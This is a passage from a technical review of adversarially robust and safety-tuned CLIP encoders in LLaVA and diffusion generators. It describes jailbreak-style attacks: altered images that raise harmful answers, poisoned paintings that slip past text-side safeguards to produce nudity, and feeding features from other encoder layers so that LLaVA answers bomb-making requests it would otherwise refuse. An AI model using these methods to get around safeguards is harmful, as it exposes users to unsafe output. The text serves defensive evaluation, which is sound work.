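Something like this may happen with FARE. The attack on the encoder raised the distance from CLIP's clean features only from 6.9 to 9.0, while the attack on LLaVA reduced the COCO score from 102.4 to 40.9. The comparison is loose, since the distances are for ImageNet pictures and for the class token, which LLaVA doesn't use. Still, nobody could have predicted a 60% drop in the COCO score from those distances.

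The distances also don't reliably predict which encoder will perform better. Among the versions trained at 2/255, FARE's features under attack were 10.2 from the original ones, and TeCoA's were 17.4. Yet in OpenFlamingo, attacked at 4/255, TeCoA had the higher average score over four captioning and question-answering tasks, 13.3 compared with 11.9. In LLaVA, FARE had the higher average, 20.1 compared with 19.0.

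Attacks on the whole system seem to exploit weaknesses of the particular encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images for OpenFlamingo with CLIP and tested them on LLaVA, which used CLIP with a different language model. LLaVA's COCO score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the adversarial ones. With FARE as its encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same adversarial images. Replacing the encoder therefore removes a weakness that many systems share.

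As with adversarial prompts, images made to attack the old encoder are a poor test of its replacement. In the 2025 paper, images made to fool LLaVA with CLIP at 4/255 had no effect on LLaVA with FARE, which scored 117.4. Images made to fool LLaVA with FARE lowered that score to 35.4, even though both versions used the same language model.

### Training the captioning model around a robust encoder

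FARE has to stay close to CLIP's features, and Malik and colleagues argue in both papers that this limits how robust it can become. They give up compatibility with CLIP and instead use an encoder that other researchers trained on attacked pictures at a much larger scale. They then train LLaVA's projection layer and language model to work with it.

The 2025 paper used two encoders, with 632 million and one billion parameters, compared with 304 million for CLIP's encoder. They were adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of images and texts, then on ImageNet. Under the ensemble attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 76.6 on COCO with the larger encoder and 35.1 with FARE. On clean images, LLaVA scored slightly lower on COCO with the larger encoder than with FARE (110.4 compared with 117.3) and was worse at reading text (24.3% compared with 33.4% on TextVQA).

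AdvXLCLIP-L, from the 2026 paper, avoids most of these losses. It is the same size as CLIP's encoder and skips the ImageNet stage. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L beats LLaVA with FARE in every column of the caption table and on TextVQA (39.0% versus 31.0% on clean pictures).

These comparisons change both the encoder and the training of the rest of LLaVA. Three other results from the 2026 paper suggest that the encoder matters more.

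- LLaVA trained around a smaller robust encoder, which had learned only from ImageNet, scored 54.3 on clean pictures and 7.3 under the ensemble attack. That is worse than FARE on both counts.
- Training LLaVA's projection layer and language model on attacked pictures while keeping ordinary CLIP lowered the clean score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the ensemble attack stayed near zero.
- The same training with AdvXLCLIP-L helped a little, raising the ensemble score from 41.6 to 43.5 and lowering the clean score from 96.1 to 92.1. When the researchers updated the encoder as well, the ensemble score fell to 35.1.

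So most of the robustness seems to come from large-scale training on attacked images, and retraining LLaVA mainly lets it use an encoder whose features don't match CLIP's.

It is unclear whether the 2026 results for FARE come from a pure swap, with no retraining of LLaVA. The paper calls FARE a "plug-and-play" method but presents its scores as part of a comparison under standard LLaVA training. The gap between 13.0 and 41.6 is due to the encoders if LLaVA was retrained for FARE too; otherwise, some of it could come from retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues' results are certainly from a swap. Their average of the COCO and Flickr30k scores fell from 96.5 to 82.0 on clean pictures, and was about 32 under the ensemble attack at 4/255. A direct test would train LLaVA around FARE and run the same attacks on that system and the swapped one.

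Even in the best of these systems, captions can get much worse while the image features change little. With AdvXLCLIP-L and the additional training on attacked pictures, the projected features of attacked and clean pictures had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The ensemble attack at 8/255 still cut the caption score from 92.1 to 43.5. The similarity may have been measured under a milder attack, but readers could easily mistake 0.95 for near-complete protection.

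Adding a robust encoder without removing the old one gives little protection. Malik and colleagues trained a LLaVA that used both CLIP and their largest robust encoder. It scored 125.9 on clean COCO images, almost as high as with CLIP alone. Under the single attack at 4/255, it scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone. The attacker only has to disturb the CLIP features, much as an unsafe prompt can get through when only one of two text encoders is protected.

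The choice depends partly on whether a developer already has a captioning model. Swapping the encoder takes far less compute than training a new model, and one FARE encoder can work in several models, including OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. A developer who is about to train a new captioning model anyway can get much more robustness by starting from an encoder like AdvXLCLIP-L.

### Accurate captions of unsafe pictures

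None of this training teaches an encoder to ignore unsafe content. As with smoothing, the encoder still represents an explicit picture as explicit, because FARE's loss trains it to match CLIP's ordinary features for that picture. LLaVA can therefore describe the picture even after someone has altered the pixels to disguise it. This helps a moderator who uses captions to find explicit pictures, but not a developer who wants LLaVA to avoid describing them, which is what Safe-CLIP is designed for.

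Schlarmann and colleagues tested something related by sending LLaVA 40 harmful requests along with a picture.

| Picture sent with the request | Harmful answers with CLIP | Harmful answers with FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Attacked at 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Attacked at 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

At an attack strength of 16/255, FARE prevented most of the additional answers that the attack had caused. It didn't reduce the number of requests that LLaVA answered without any attack, which was about a dozen. The requests are typed text, which doesn't pass through the image encoder.

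Very large changes to the picture can cancel the benefit of a robust encoder. In the 2025 paper, Malik and colleagues paired attacked pictures with about 1,200 prompts intended to produce toxic text. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, LLaVA produced 573 toxic outputs with CLIP and 274 with FARE. At 128/255, about half the pixel range, it produced 541 with CLIP and 626 with FARE.

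They also used HADES, an attack that puts harmful words and a harmful generated image visibly into the picture. A robust encoder is supposed to represent such content faithfully. HADES succeeded 62.4% of the time with CLIP and 55.9% with FARE. Part of that small drop may occur because FARE is worse at reading text, which the attack relies on. But Sim-CLIP scored even lower than FARE on TextVQA (24.9% compared with 33.4%), and HADES succeeded against it about as often (55.8%).

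## Robust encoders in diffusion models prompted by images or text

FARE's developers tested it in captioning models, but some image generators also use CLIP's image encoder to process pictures given as prompts. In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) put FARE-trained encoders into such generators. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the same training idea to text encoders and used them in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL in place of the originals. Both studies left the generator unchanged and evaluated the pictures it made.

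### Global and grid adapters

Ye and colleagues' first image-prompt adapter gives the generator a pooled embedding of the user's picture. Chen and colleagues call this the global type.

A pooled embedding can lose detail, so Ye and colleagues also built a grid-type version that takes the patch features from the encoder's second-to-last layer. A small network condenses these features into 16 vectors for the generator. The output resembles the user's picture more closely, including its layout, but varies less from one attempt to the next.

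In both types, the user can set a weight λ for the picture:

$$Z=Z_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,Z_{\text{image}}$$

The two terms are the outputs of the text and image cross-attention layers. At λ = 0 the image prompt has no effect, and a larger λ reduces the relative influence of the text.

### Harmless-looking pictures that lead to unsafe output

Chen and colleagues consider a user who downloads a painting to imitate its style, unaware that someone has altered its pixels. The painting looks normal, but its encoder features resemble those of an explicit picture, so the generator may draw nudity. The user, who asked for nothing unsafe, may blame the company that runs the generator.

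The researchers tested this on five combinations of generator and adapter, using 20 paintings and 50 text prompts per painting. The alteration could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. At λ = 1, Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 77.0% to 95.8% of the pictures made from altered paintings, and at most 7.0% of those made from the originals. Even with changes of 2/255, which Schlarmann and colleagues consider imperceptible, the checker flagged 20.7% to 55.5% of the pictures.

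Systems that follow image prompts more faithfully tend to be more vulnerable. One older adapter, which copies only a picture's style, produced flagged output 10.6% of the time under attack, but only 12.0% of the time when openly given an explicit picture. Its low rate under attack therefore reflects how poorly it follows pictures, not resistance to attack.

### Why defences on the text side weaken

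Many safeguards for diffusion models act on the text prompt or on how the generator responds to it. An image prompt bypasses them because it enters the generator through separate layers.

Suppose a safeguard pushes the picture away from nudity with a strength of 1, and an altered painting pushes it towards nudity with a strength of 2λ. The combined push is away from nudity at λ = 0.25 but towards it at λ = 1, although the safeguard works the same in both cases.

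Chen and colleagues observed this with SAFREE, a method that adjusts the text conditioning while the generator runs. The table gives the share of pictures flagged among those that SDXL with a global adapter generated from altered paintings.

| Weight of the image prompt | No safeguard | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 41.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 79.9% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 85.1% | 63.8% |

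SAFREE seemed to nearly solve the problem at a weight of 0.5 but became less effective at higher weights, so a developer who tested it only at 0.5 would overestimate it. Negative prompts also became less effective as the weight rose, as did Safe Latent Diffusion, except at its strongest setting. That setting made the generator follow unaltered paintings noticeably less well.

The same weakness should affect safety-tuned text encoders such as Safe-CLIP, though Chen and colleagues did not test that combination.

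Changing the generator's own weights did not reliably help either. ESD-u aims to remove a concept regardless of the prompt by retraining the denoiser's layers outside cross-attention. After this retraining, adversarial text prompts still produced flagged pictures 39.8% of the time, and altered paintings nearly 80% of the time. The generator had evidently kept much of its ability to draw nudity.

Results for SafeGen, which retrains the generator to blur nude bodies, depend on which classifier is used. At λ = 1, NudeNet found nudity in 16.6% of the pictures, but the safety checker flagged 95.7%. Chen and colleagues found that bodies often remained recognisable through the blur and that SafeGen worked poorly on small figures. NudeNet's low rate overstates the protection because blurred pictures are harder for it to classify.

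Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, found similar failures with harmless subjects. They tested three methods that retrain Stable Diffusion v1.4 to stop drawing a chosen kind of object, such as an aeroplane. With ordinary text prompts, the object appeared in 96.1% of pictures before retraining and in 15.0% to 26.5% after it.

They then replaced the random starting noise with noise calculated from an existing picture of the object, a common step in image editing. With methods trained without adversarial prompts, the object returned in over 90% of pictures in the worst case, even when the text prompt was empty. A safer text encoder could hardly prevent this, because an empty prompt gives it nothing to redirect.

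A test that varies only the text prompt therefore leaves much of the generator premise unchecked.

### FARE in place of the adapter's encoder

Another limitation of safeguards in the generator is that they may prevent nudity but do not restore the style of the painting that an innocent user wanted, so the user probably gets the wrong picture even if it is safe. With SAFREE at λ = 1, the output's CLIP similarity to the original painting was 0.81 when the painting was unaltered and 0.53 when it was altered.

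A robust encoder addresses the cause, because FARE trains it to give an altered picture nearly the same features as the original. Chen and colleagues trained a large OpenCLIP image encoder this way, with pictures altered by up to 4/255, and put it into adapters that others had trained with the ordinary encoder.

For the global type in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FARE reduced unsafe output about as well as ESD-u and negative prompts, with a similar loss of fidelity. Unlike those two methods, FARE lost little of its effect as the weight rose. It also made the output from altered paintings look more like the originals.

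FARE protected grid adapters, though not completely. There was less reason to expect this, because FARE's training acts on the pooled embedding, while grid adapters use patch features from an earlier layer. The table shows how often pictures generated from altered paintings were flagged, under the version of the attack that worked better on grid adapters.

| Weight of the image prompt | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, FARE | SDXL, original encoder | SDXL, FARE |
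|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 23.2% | 49.6% | 10.3% |
| 0.75 | 94.8% | 32.9% | 94.7% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.8% | 95.8% | 26.9% |

Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that FARE makes the encoder more robust overall, which fits the results in LLaVA, which also uses patch features. But the rates are still high. At full weight, an altered painting leads to a flagged picture about a third of the time with FARE in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the rate rises with the weight here too.

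With unaltered paintings, the swap raised the share of flagged pictures at λ = 1 from 7.0% to 12.5% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 3.6% to 7.3% in SDXL. Some of these flags may be false alarms, because the safety checker tends to misjudge abstract or malformed pictures, and an encoder whose features don't quite fit the adapter could produce more such pictures. NudeNet's rates were much lower, at 2.9% and 0.5%. Still, a company whose users rarely meet altered pictures might see more flags after the swap than before.

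Fidelity, measured as the output's similarity to the unaltered painting, was 0.73 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.75 in SDXL at full weight. With altered paintings, it fell to 0.66 and 0.64, still well above SAFREE's 0.53, although SAFREE's test used a global adapter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FARE still shifts the encoder's features somewhat from the originals. They suggest training the adapter further with the robust encoder, which would go beyond simply replacing the encoder.

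#### Clothes and faces

Chen and colleagues also tested a virtual try-on system, which shows a person wearing a garment from a second picture. With the original encoder, altered garment pictures led to flagged output 83.3% of the time. With FARE the rate was 7.8%, slightly above the 5.6% for unaltered garments.

For ordinary garments, the swap hardly changed the results, which had a similarity of 0.98 to those from the original encoder. This is probably because the system has a separate network for the garment's texture, so its generator depends less on CLIP for detail than the painting systems do.

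The results were worse for faces. The generator replaced the face in a portrait with one from another picture, and a face-recognition model measured how similar the two faces were.

| Similarity of the output to | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, FARE | SDXL, original encoder | SDXL, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's face picture, unaltered | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| The attacker's chosen face, after alteration | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
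| The attacker's chosen face, supplied openly | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The attack almost completely failed against FARE, since unaltered pictures already had similarities of 0.08 and 0.10 to the attacker's chosen face. It failed partly because FARE is worse at conveying faces in general. But FARE still conveyed the openly supplied face much better than the hidden one, so it must also have resisted the alteration itself.

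The first row shows that this protection came with a loss of similarity to the user's own picture, which fell by nearly half in SDXL. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is that FARE's training pictures came from ImageNet, which contains few faces. The loss would be hard to predict from tests on paintings or clothes.

As in captioning models, FARE isn't designed to protect against a user who openly supplies an explicit picture.

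#### How strong the attacks were

All of these attacks targeted only the image encoder. In LLaVA, attacks on the whole system did far more damage than expected from the encoder's own scores, and the same could be true here. An attacker with access to the generator could therefore achieve at least the rates measured with FARE, and possibly higher ones.

The choice of attack mattered in another of Chen and colleagues' tests, which evaluated DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the picture before encoding it. DiffPure at first seemed about as good as FARE, but it did clearly worse when they adapted the attack to the randomness in the cleaning.

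### Training a text encoder to tolerate misspellings

A small change to a text prompt can also greatly change CLIP's features. Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning) to make text encoders more robust to such changes. Levenshtein distance is the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another.

LEAF uses FARE's loss with text in place of images, and its training attack can change one character. Training on 80,000 captions brings the features of the most damaging misspelling closer to the original encoder's features for the correct text.

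Changing a pixel by 2/255 hardly ever alters what a picture shows, but changing one letter can turn a "bear" into a "beer" or a "stop sign" into a "shop sign". An encoder that gave both versions the same features would be robust to the change but wrong about the meaning. LEAF therefore excludes changes that create a new English word.

This restriction reduces how much ordinary performance is lost to LEAF. The researchers paired the text encoder with a FARE image encoder, and before LEAF the pair classified 74.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. After LEAF, it classified 72.6% correctly with the restriction and 65.5% without it. Without the restriction, the features of different class names also moved closer together, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

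In a test of the encoder itself, CLIP sorted news texts into four topics after an attack changed one character in each text. LEAF raised the accuracy from about 44% to 63%.

### LEAF in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL

Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and both text encoders in SDXL with LEAF versions, and generated pictures from COCO captions. They attacked each encoder by searching for the misspellings that changed its features most.

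They measured the result with CLIPScore, the similarity between the *correct* caption and the generated picture, computed with a separate CLIP model. Higher scores are better.

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

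Swapping in the robust encoder works in both generators. It makes results slightly worse on correctly spelled captions, less so in SDXL, and helps more as the number of misspellings grows, although training used only single-character changes.

LEAF's benefit is much smaller in the generated images than in the text features. With one character changed, the cosine similarity between the features of the correct and misspelled captions was 0.56 for Stable Diffusion 1.5's original encoder and 0.87 for LEAF, so LEAF reduced the gap from a perfect 1 by about 70%. The misspelling lowered the images' CLIPScore by 4.0 points with the original encoder and 3.0 points with LEAF, so LEAF reduced that drop by only about a quarter.

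On Flickr30k captions with one misspelling, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 30.7 with its original encoder and 30.4 with LEAF. The misspelling lowered the score less with LEAF, but LEAF had started from a lower score on correct captions. With two misspellings, LEAF was ahead by 0.7 points.

As in the study of image prompts, the attack used only the encoder. An attack that also used the denoiser might find more damaging misspellings for both encoders, and could narrow or widen the gap between them.

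The misspellings are also unlike most people's typing errors. One altered caption for Stable Diffusion began "A woma6n posing". *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) likewise criticizes this kind of training because real users rarely put such symbols and digits into their queries. The scores are therefore a better guide to deliberate tampering than to everyday typing.

#### Fewer flagged pictures from harmless captions

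Misspellings also made Stable Diffusion 1.5 trigger its safety filter more often, even though the COCO captions were harmless. Changing two characters in a caption raised the share of flagged pictures from 0.64% to 2.16% with the original encoder, but only from 0.46% to 0.62% with LEAF.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues were surprised that LEAF triggered the filter less often than Safe-CLIP, which had a rate of 1.08% with two characters changed. But with three changed, Safe-CLIP had the lower rate (1.10%, compared with 1.26% for LEAF), and with four the rates were almost equal.

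This doesn't make LEAF a substitute for a safety-tuned encoder. The test measured how often harmless requests accidentally produced unsafe pictures. LEAF is trained to preserve the original features of every text, so a plain request for violence should still reach the generator intact.

### Changing the text and the picture together

A generator with an image-prompt adapter could use LEAF to encode text and FARE to encode images. Each encoder protects only its own input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a CLIP model with a robust text encoder and an ordinary image encoder, and it classified none of the attacked images correctly. When both encoders were robust, CLIP kept most of the benefit of each.

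Those tests attacked the text or the picture, but never both at once. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately, and they state that they did not study joint attacks, which might still succeed.

The adapter adds the image term, multiplied by λ, to the text term, so changes in the two can add up. Suppose the robust text encoder limits the change a misspelling can cause in the text term to 1, and the robust image encoder limits the change in the image term to 1 at λ = 1. If the generator's output stays safe as long as the sum moves by less than 1.5, the system passes when each input is attacked separately. But an attacker who changes both inputs could move the sum by 2, which exceeds that limit. A larger λ makes this worse because it multiplies the change in the image term.

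### Recovering the text from its features

LEAF also changed how much of a caption can be recovered from its features, which its developers regard as a benefit. They encoded 100 COCO captions and used a search program to reconstruct each one from its features alone. The table shows the share of the original words that appeared in the reconstruction, in any order.

| Text encoder | Original | LEAF |
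|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.4% | 46.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 33.5% | 49.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 43.7% | 54.8% |

ViT-L/14 is the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that the features of robust encoders are easier to interpret.

The same result could harm privacy. A company might store the features of its users' prompts instead of the prompts, for example to run a search index. Anyone with those features and a copy of the encoder could recover nearly half the words if the encoder was trained with LEAF, compared with about a third for the original encoder. The recovered words were badly out of order, but a name or an illness can be revealing on its own.

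It is less clear that LEAF's features contain more information about the text. The search program changes its guess step by step to bring the guess's features closer to the target, and it reached an average similarity of 0.95 with LEAF, compared with 0.89 with the original ViT-L/14. The original features may hold just as many of the words in a form that is harder for this program to recover. A program trained specifically to reverse the original encoder might recover them too, in which case the swap would reduce privacy less than the table suggests.

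## When the generator reads a different layer from the one tested

FARE's loss acts only on the pooled embedding, but FARE partly protected grid adapters, which use patch features from an earlier layer. Safe-CLIP's losses also constrain different features from the ones Stable Diffusion and LLaVA receive.

### Which features Safe-CLIP's losses constrain

All four losses that Poppi and colleagues use compare pooled embeddings, which are single vectors in the space that CLIP's two encoders share. Their published code includes scripts for connecting the tuned encoders to Stable Diffusion and LLaVA, which have different interfaces. The table compares the losses with the inputs of several generators.

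| Generator | Features it receives from CLIP | Part that the losses constrain directly |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Last layer, every text position | The end marker's vector |
| SDXL, older encoder only | Second-to-last layer, every text position | None |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Second-to-last layer, 576 patches | None |
| Global image-prompt adapter | Pooled embedding | All |
| Grid image-prompt adapter | Second-to-last layer, patches | None |

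Stable Diffusion 1 pads every prompt to 77 positions. "A dog on a beach" fills seven of them with a start marker, five words and an end marker, and padding fills the other 70. The pooled embedding depends only on the end marker's vector in the last layer. The padding comes after the end marker, so no layer's padding vectors affect the pooled embedding.

Each layer applies the same weights at every position, so an update that moves the end marker's vector will usually move the vectors at other positions too, but the loss doesn't determine where they go. Suppose each word's vector is a single number and the end marker's vector is the average of two words' vectors. An encoder that gives the words 3 and −3 has the same average as one that gives them 0 and 0. Both encoders have the same loss, but a generator that receives the words' vectors gets different inputs from each.

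The padding may help explain why Safe-CLIP works in Stable Diffusion 1 anyway. The tokenizer fills the empty positions with copies of the end marker. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) shows that the features of these copies cluster with those of the end marker, and that both can have high cross-attention scores. In the dog example, 71 of the 77 positions hold the end marker or a copy of it. If each of these had a score of 0 and the word "beach" had a score of 2, the word would get only about 9% of the attention weight shared among these 72 positions. Redirecting the end marker's vector could therefore change much of what the denoiser receives.

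This can't be the whole explanation, though. Stable Diffusion 2's OpenCLIP encoder pads with a token other than the end marker, yet Safe-CLIP cut unsafe pictures on I2P by 53% in that model, compared with 38% in version 1.4. A direct test would give the denoiser Safe-CLIP's features at the end marker and padding and the original CLIP's features at the words, then do the reverse. Comparing the unsafe rates would show which positions provide the protection.

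*SafeGuider* (2025) describes a filter that uses only the end marker's vector to judge whether a prompt is unsafe. The paper reports similar patterns in the encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1, so this vector evidently carries a lot of information about safety. But a filter needs to find the unsafe content in only one vector, while a safe encoder has to remove it from every vector that the generator uses.

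LLaVA-1.5 skips the encoder's last layer, so changes that training makes there don't reach the language model. If a tuned encoder still represented explicit content in its second-to-last layer and removed it only in the last one, its pooled embeddings would look safe, but LLaVA would still receive the explicit content. The loss also constrains individual patches only weakly, because patches in the second-to-last layer affect the pooled embedding only through the class token's attention. If that attention is spread evenly over 577 positions, each patch has less than 0.2% of the weight, but the language model receives every patch in full.

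The large drop in LLaVA-1.5's unsafe captions implies that much of the effect of Safe-CLIP's training reaches the second-to-last layer. But another training run could reach an equally low loss with more of the change in the last layer, and LLaVA would then be less safe even though the encoder scored just as well.

### Harmful answers with features from other layers

In *Unfair Alignment* (2024), Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues tested what happens when a vision-language model receives features from a different encoder layer than usual. They expanded the paper in 2025 as *Layer-wise Alignment*.

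They paired ten harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, with ten harmless pictures, such as a city skyline. For each of the 100 pairs, they took the picture's features from a chosen layer and sent them through the usual projection layer to the language model. All layers produce features of the same shape, so the system runs without an error with any of them. The weights and the typed request stayed the same.

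LLaVA-1.5 refused to explain how to make a bomb when it used its normal features, but began to list materials when it used features from layer 9 or 15. LLaVA-NeXT, a later version, likewise refused a request about drug equipment when it used its normal features, but answered it when it used features from layers 10 and 12.

The researchers measured harm with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify conversations, which labelled each answer as harmful or not. They also used Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive text, to give each answer a toxicity score. The 2025 version adds a reward model, which predicts how much people would prefer an answer (higher is better), and three human raters, who did not know which layer an answer came from. The table shows averages for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder has 24 layers.

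| Measure | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Llama Guard, 2024 version | 50.0% | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Harmful, Llama Guard, 2025 version | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Harmful, human raters | 29.5% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
| Toxicity score | 8.2 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Reward score (higher is better) | 0.57 | −0.34 | −0.52 |

The toxicity scores are the same in both versions of the paper, so the answers probably were too. The gap of 23 to 27 points between the two Llama Guard rows would then come from how the researchers ran the classifier, perhaps because they used a different release.

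Bachu and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers are less safe than late ones. Llama Guard's results support this, but human raters found the fewest harmful answers with early layers and the most with late ones. In a second test with COCO photographs, the raters again found the fewest harmful answers with early layers, at 39.7%, compared with 83.3% for middle layers and 64.4% for late ones.

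The likely reason is that features from early layers often lead to broken or incomplete answers. With layer 7, for example, LLaVA-1.5 said it could make a bomb from household items but didn't explain how. Llama Guard classified the answer as harmful, while the reward model gave it a slightly positive score. The toxicity score can also be misleading, since a polite refusal that repeated the words of the request scored 42, compared with 1.7 for a bare apology.

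The human ratings come from a small sample. Each rater judged 200 answers, or about 17 for each combination of test, layer group and training condition if the researchers divided them evenly. Still, the ratings suggest that connecting a layer near the usual one by mistake may be more dangerous than connecting a distant one. The features of nearby layers seem different enough to weaken refusals but similar enough to keep the answers fluent, so a developer who connected layer 19 by accident might not notice anything wrong.

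Llama 3.2, which had safety training with pictures, was much less affected. On average, Llama Guard flagged 13.7% of its answers with layers 1 to 10, 0.4% with layers 11 to 20 and 1.3% with layers 21 to 32. The rate varied widely among the first ten layers, reaching 58% for the worst one.

### Training the language model on other layers

In the 2025 version, Bachu and colleagues try to fix the problem with reinforcement learning. LLaVA-1.5 answers harmful requests using features from one chosen layer, a reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Limits on each update keep the model close to its original behaviour. The researchers update small matrices added to the language model, with a separate training run for each layer. They compare this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers.

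| Layers | Llama Guard, before | Llama Guard, supervised | Llama Guard, reinforcement | Human raters, before | Human raters, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 51.2% | 45.2% | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 69.0% | 47.5% | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 45.2% | 21.3% | 66.0% | 12.7% |

Reinforcement learning lowered the average rate from 64.6% to 38.0% according to Llama Guard and from 50.2% to 16.7% according to the human raters. LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed about the same. It also refused slightly fewer harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (4.0%, down from 4.7%). But many harmful answers remained, and training for one layer may not help with another. The researchers leave a method that covers all layers at once to future work.

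### Harmful content or unfamiliar features?

The pictures in this experiment were harmless and unrelated to the requests, so the harmful content came from the typed text, not from the encoder's features. The results are therefore unlikely to mean that earlier layers contain harmful information that later layers remove.

Bachu and colleagues give a more plausible explanation. The language model learned to refuse while receiving features from one layer. When a harmful request comes with features from another layer, the input is unlike those in its training, and the refusal doesn't carry over. The success of the additional training fits this explanation, because it changed only the language model. But that success doesn't prove the explanation, because safety training could also have taught the model to refuse despite some real difference in what the layers contain.

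Researchers could separate the explanations by training one LLaVA on features from layer 23 and another on features from layer 9, using the same data, and then testing each with both layers. If unfamiliarity is the cause, each model should refuse more reliably with the layer it was trained on. If something about layer 9 itself weakens refusals, both models should refuse less reliably with layer 9. A simpler test, without further training, would give the ordinary LLaVA random vectors with the same average and spread as layer 9's features. If harmful answers rose as much as they do with layer 9, the content of the features could not be the cause.

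Models suitable for the main experiment already exist. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) trained LLaVA-style models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on features from different CLIP layers. Deep layers were essential for reading text, but shallow and middle layers did substantially better at counting and locating objects. So a language model can use early layers if it has been trained on them, which suggests that the broken answers in Bachu and colleagues' tests came from the mismatch between the layer used in training and the one used in testing. Running Bachu and colleagues' harmful requests on these models would show whether that mismatch also explains the refusal results.

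The pictures in those tests were harmless, so the tests don't show whether a safety-tuned encoder leaves unsafe visual content in some of its layers. To find out, researchers would need to give the system unsafe pictures with a harmless question, as Poppi and colleagues did with Safe-CLIP, and vary which layer the system reads.

### Testing the features that the generator receives

A developer can check for a layer mismatch before generating any images or captions by measuring the claimed property on the features the generator receives. The safest way to get these features is to run the complete system and save the vectors as they leave the encoder, before they enter cross-attention in Stable Diffusion or the projection layer in LLaVA. Descriptions of a system are less reliable. For example, Bachu and colleagues label LLaVA-1.5's original setting as layer 24, while Hugging Face's default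 is layer 23.

For an encoder trained by redirection, the developer can compare the new encoder's features for an unsafe prompt with the old encoder's features for a paired harmless prompt. The best pairs differ in a single word, with the same number of tokens in both versions, so that the token positions line up. The comparison should include distance as well as cosine similarity, since cross-attention is sensitive to vector length.

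The comparison should report the lowest similarity at any position as well as the average. If 76 positions match perfectly and the one with the unsafe word has a similarity of 0.2, the average is still 0.99. Measuring the original encoder on the same pairs gives a baseline, which may be high because so many positions hold padding.

For an adversarially robust encoder, the developer has to rerun the attack against the patch features, because the change to a picture that moves the pooled embedding most may not be the one that moves the patch features most.

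Some generators use several layers at once, and each layer needs to be measured separately. *Multi-Layer Visual Feature Fusion in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares models that combine different sets of layers, including one that uses layers 3, 18 and 23. An encoder that is safe in layer 23 could still pass unsafe content to that model through layer 3.

If the property holds for the pooled embedding but not for the features this generator reads, the developer can't rely on the claim for this generator. If it also holds for those features, that supports the encoder premise, but the developer still has to test the generator premise separately, because a generator can go wrong even with accurate features.

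Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, show this with 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region. In one pair, a traffic light is red in one picture but not in the other. They asked three vision-language models whether each picture made a request such as "Can I cross now?" unsafe, and separately asked about the changed detail. The models wrongly judged 78 unsafe combinations of picture and request to be safe. In 61 of these, they had correctly identified the detail, so the information had reached the language model.

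The researchers copied internal vectors between runs on the safe and unsafe pictures, and traced the failure to the step where information passes from the picture's tokens to the text after them. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) similarly finds that in another model, Qwen2-VL, signs of danger in a picture weaken as they pass through the language model's layers. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then strengthened the attention from the text to the most relevant picture tokens, which corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards without changing the encoder.

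## What a safety claim for an encoder must state

An integrator (a developer who puts someone else's encoder into a generator) usually knows little about the encoder beyond what its supplier has published. A claim like "this encoder ignores unsafe content" is too vague to rely on. A usable claim has nine parts, and omitting any of them risks a failure that researchers have already observed.

1. The exact weights and their provenance. At least two encoders go by the name Safe-CLIP, and they appear to differ in safety.
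2. The property and the kinds of harm it covers. Poppi and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 retrained to remove nudity. On unsafe ViSU captions, it cut unsafe pictures by 65% for sexual content but by only 34% overall.
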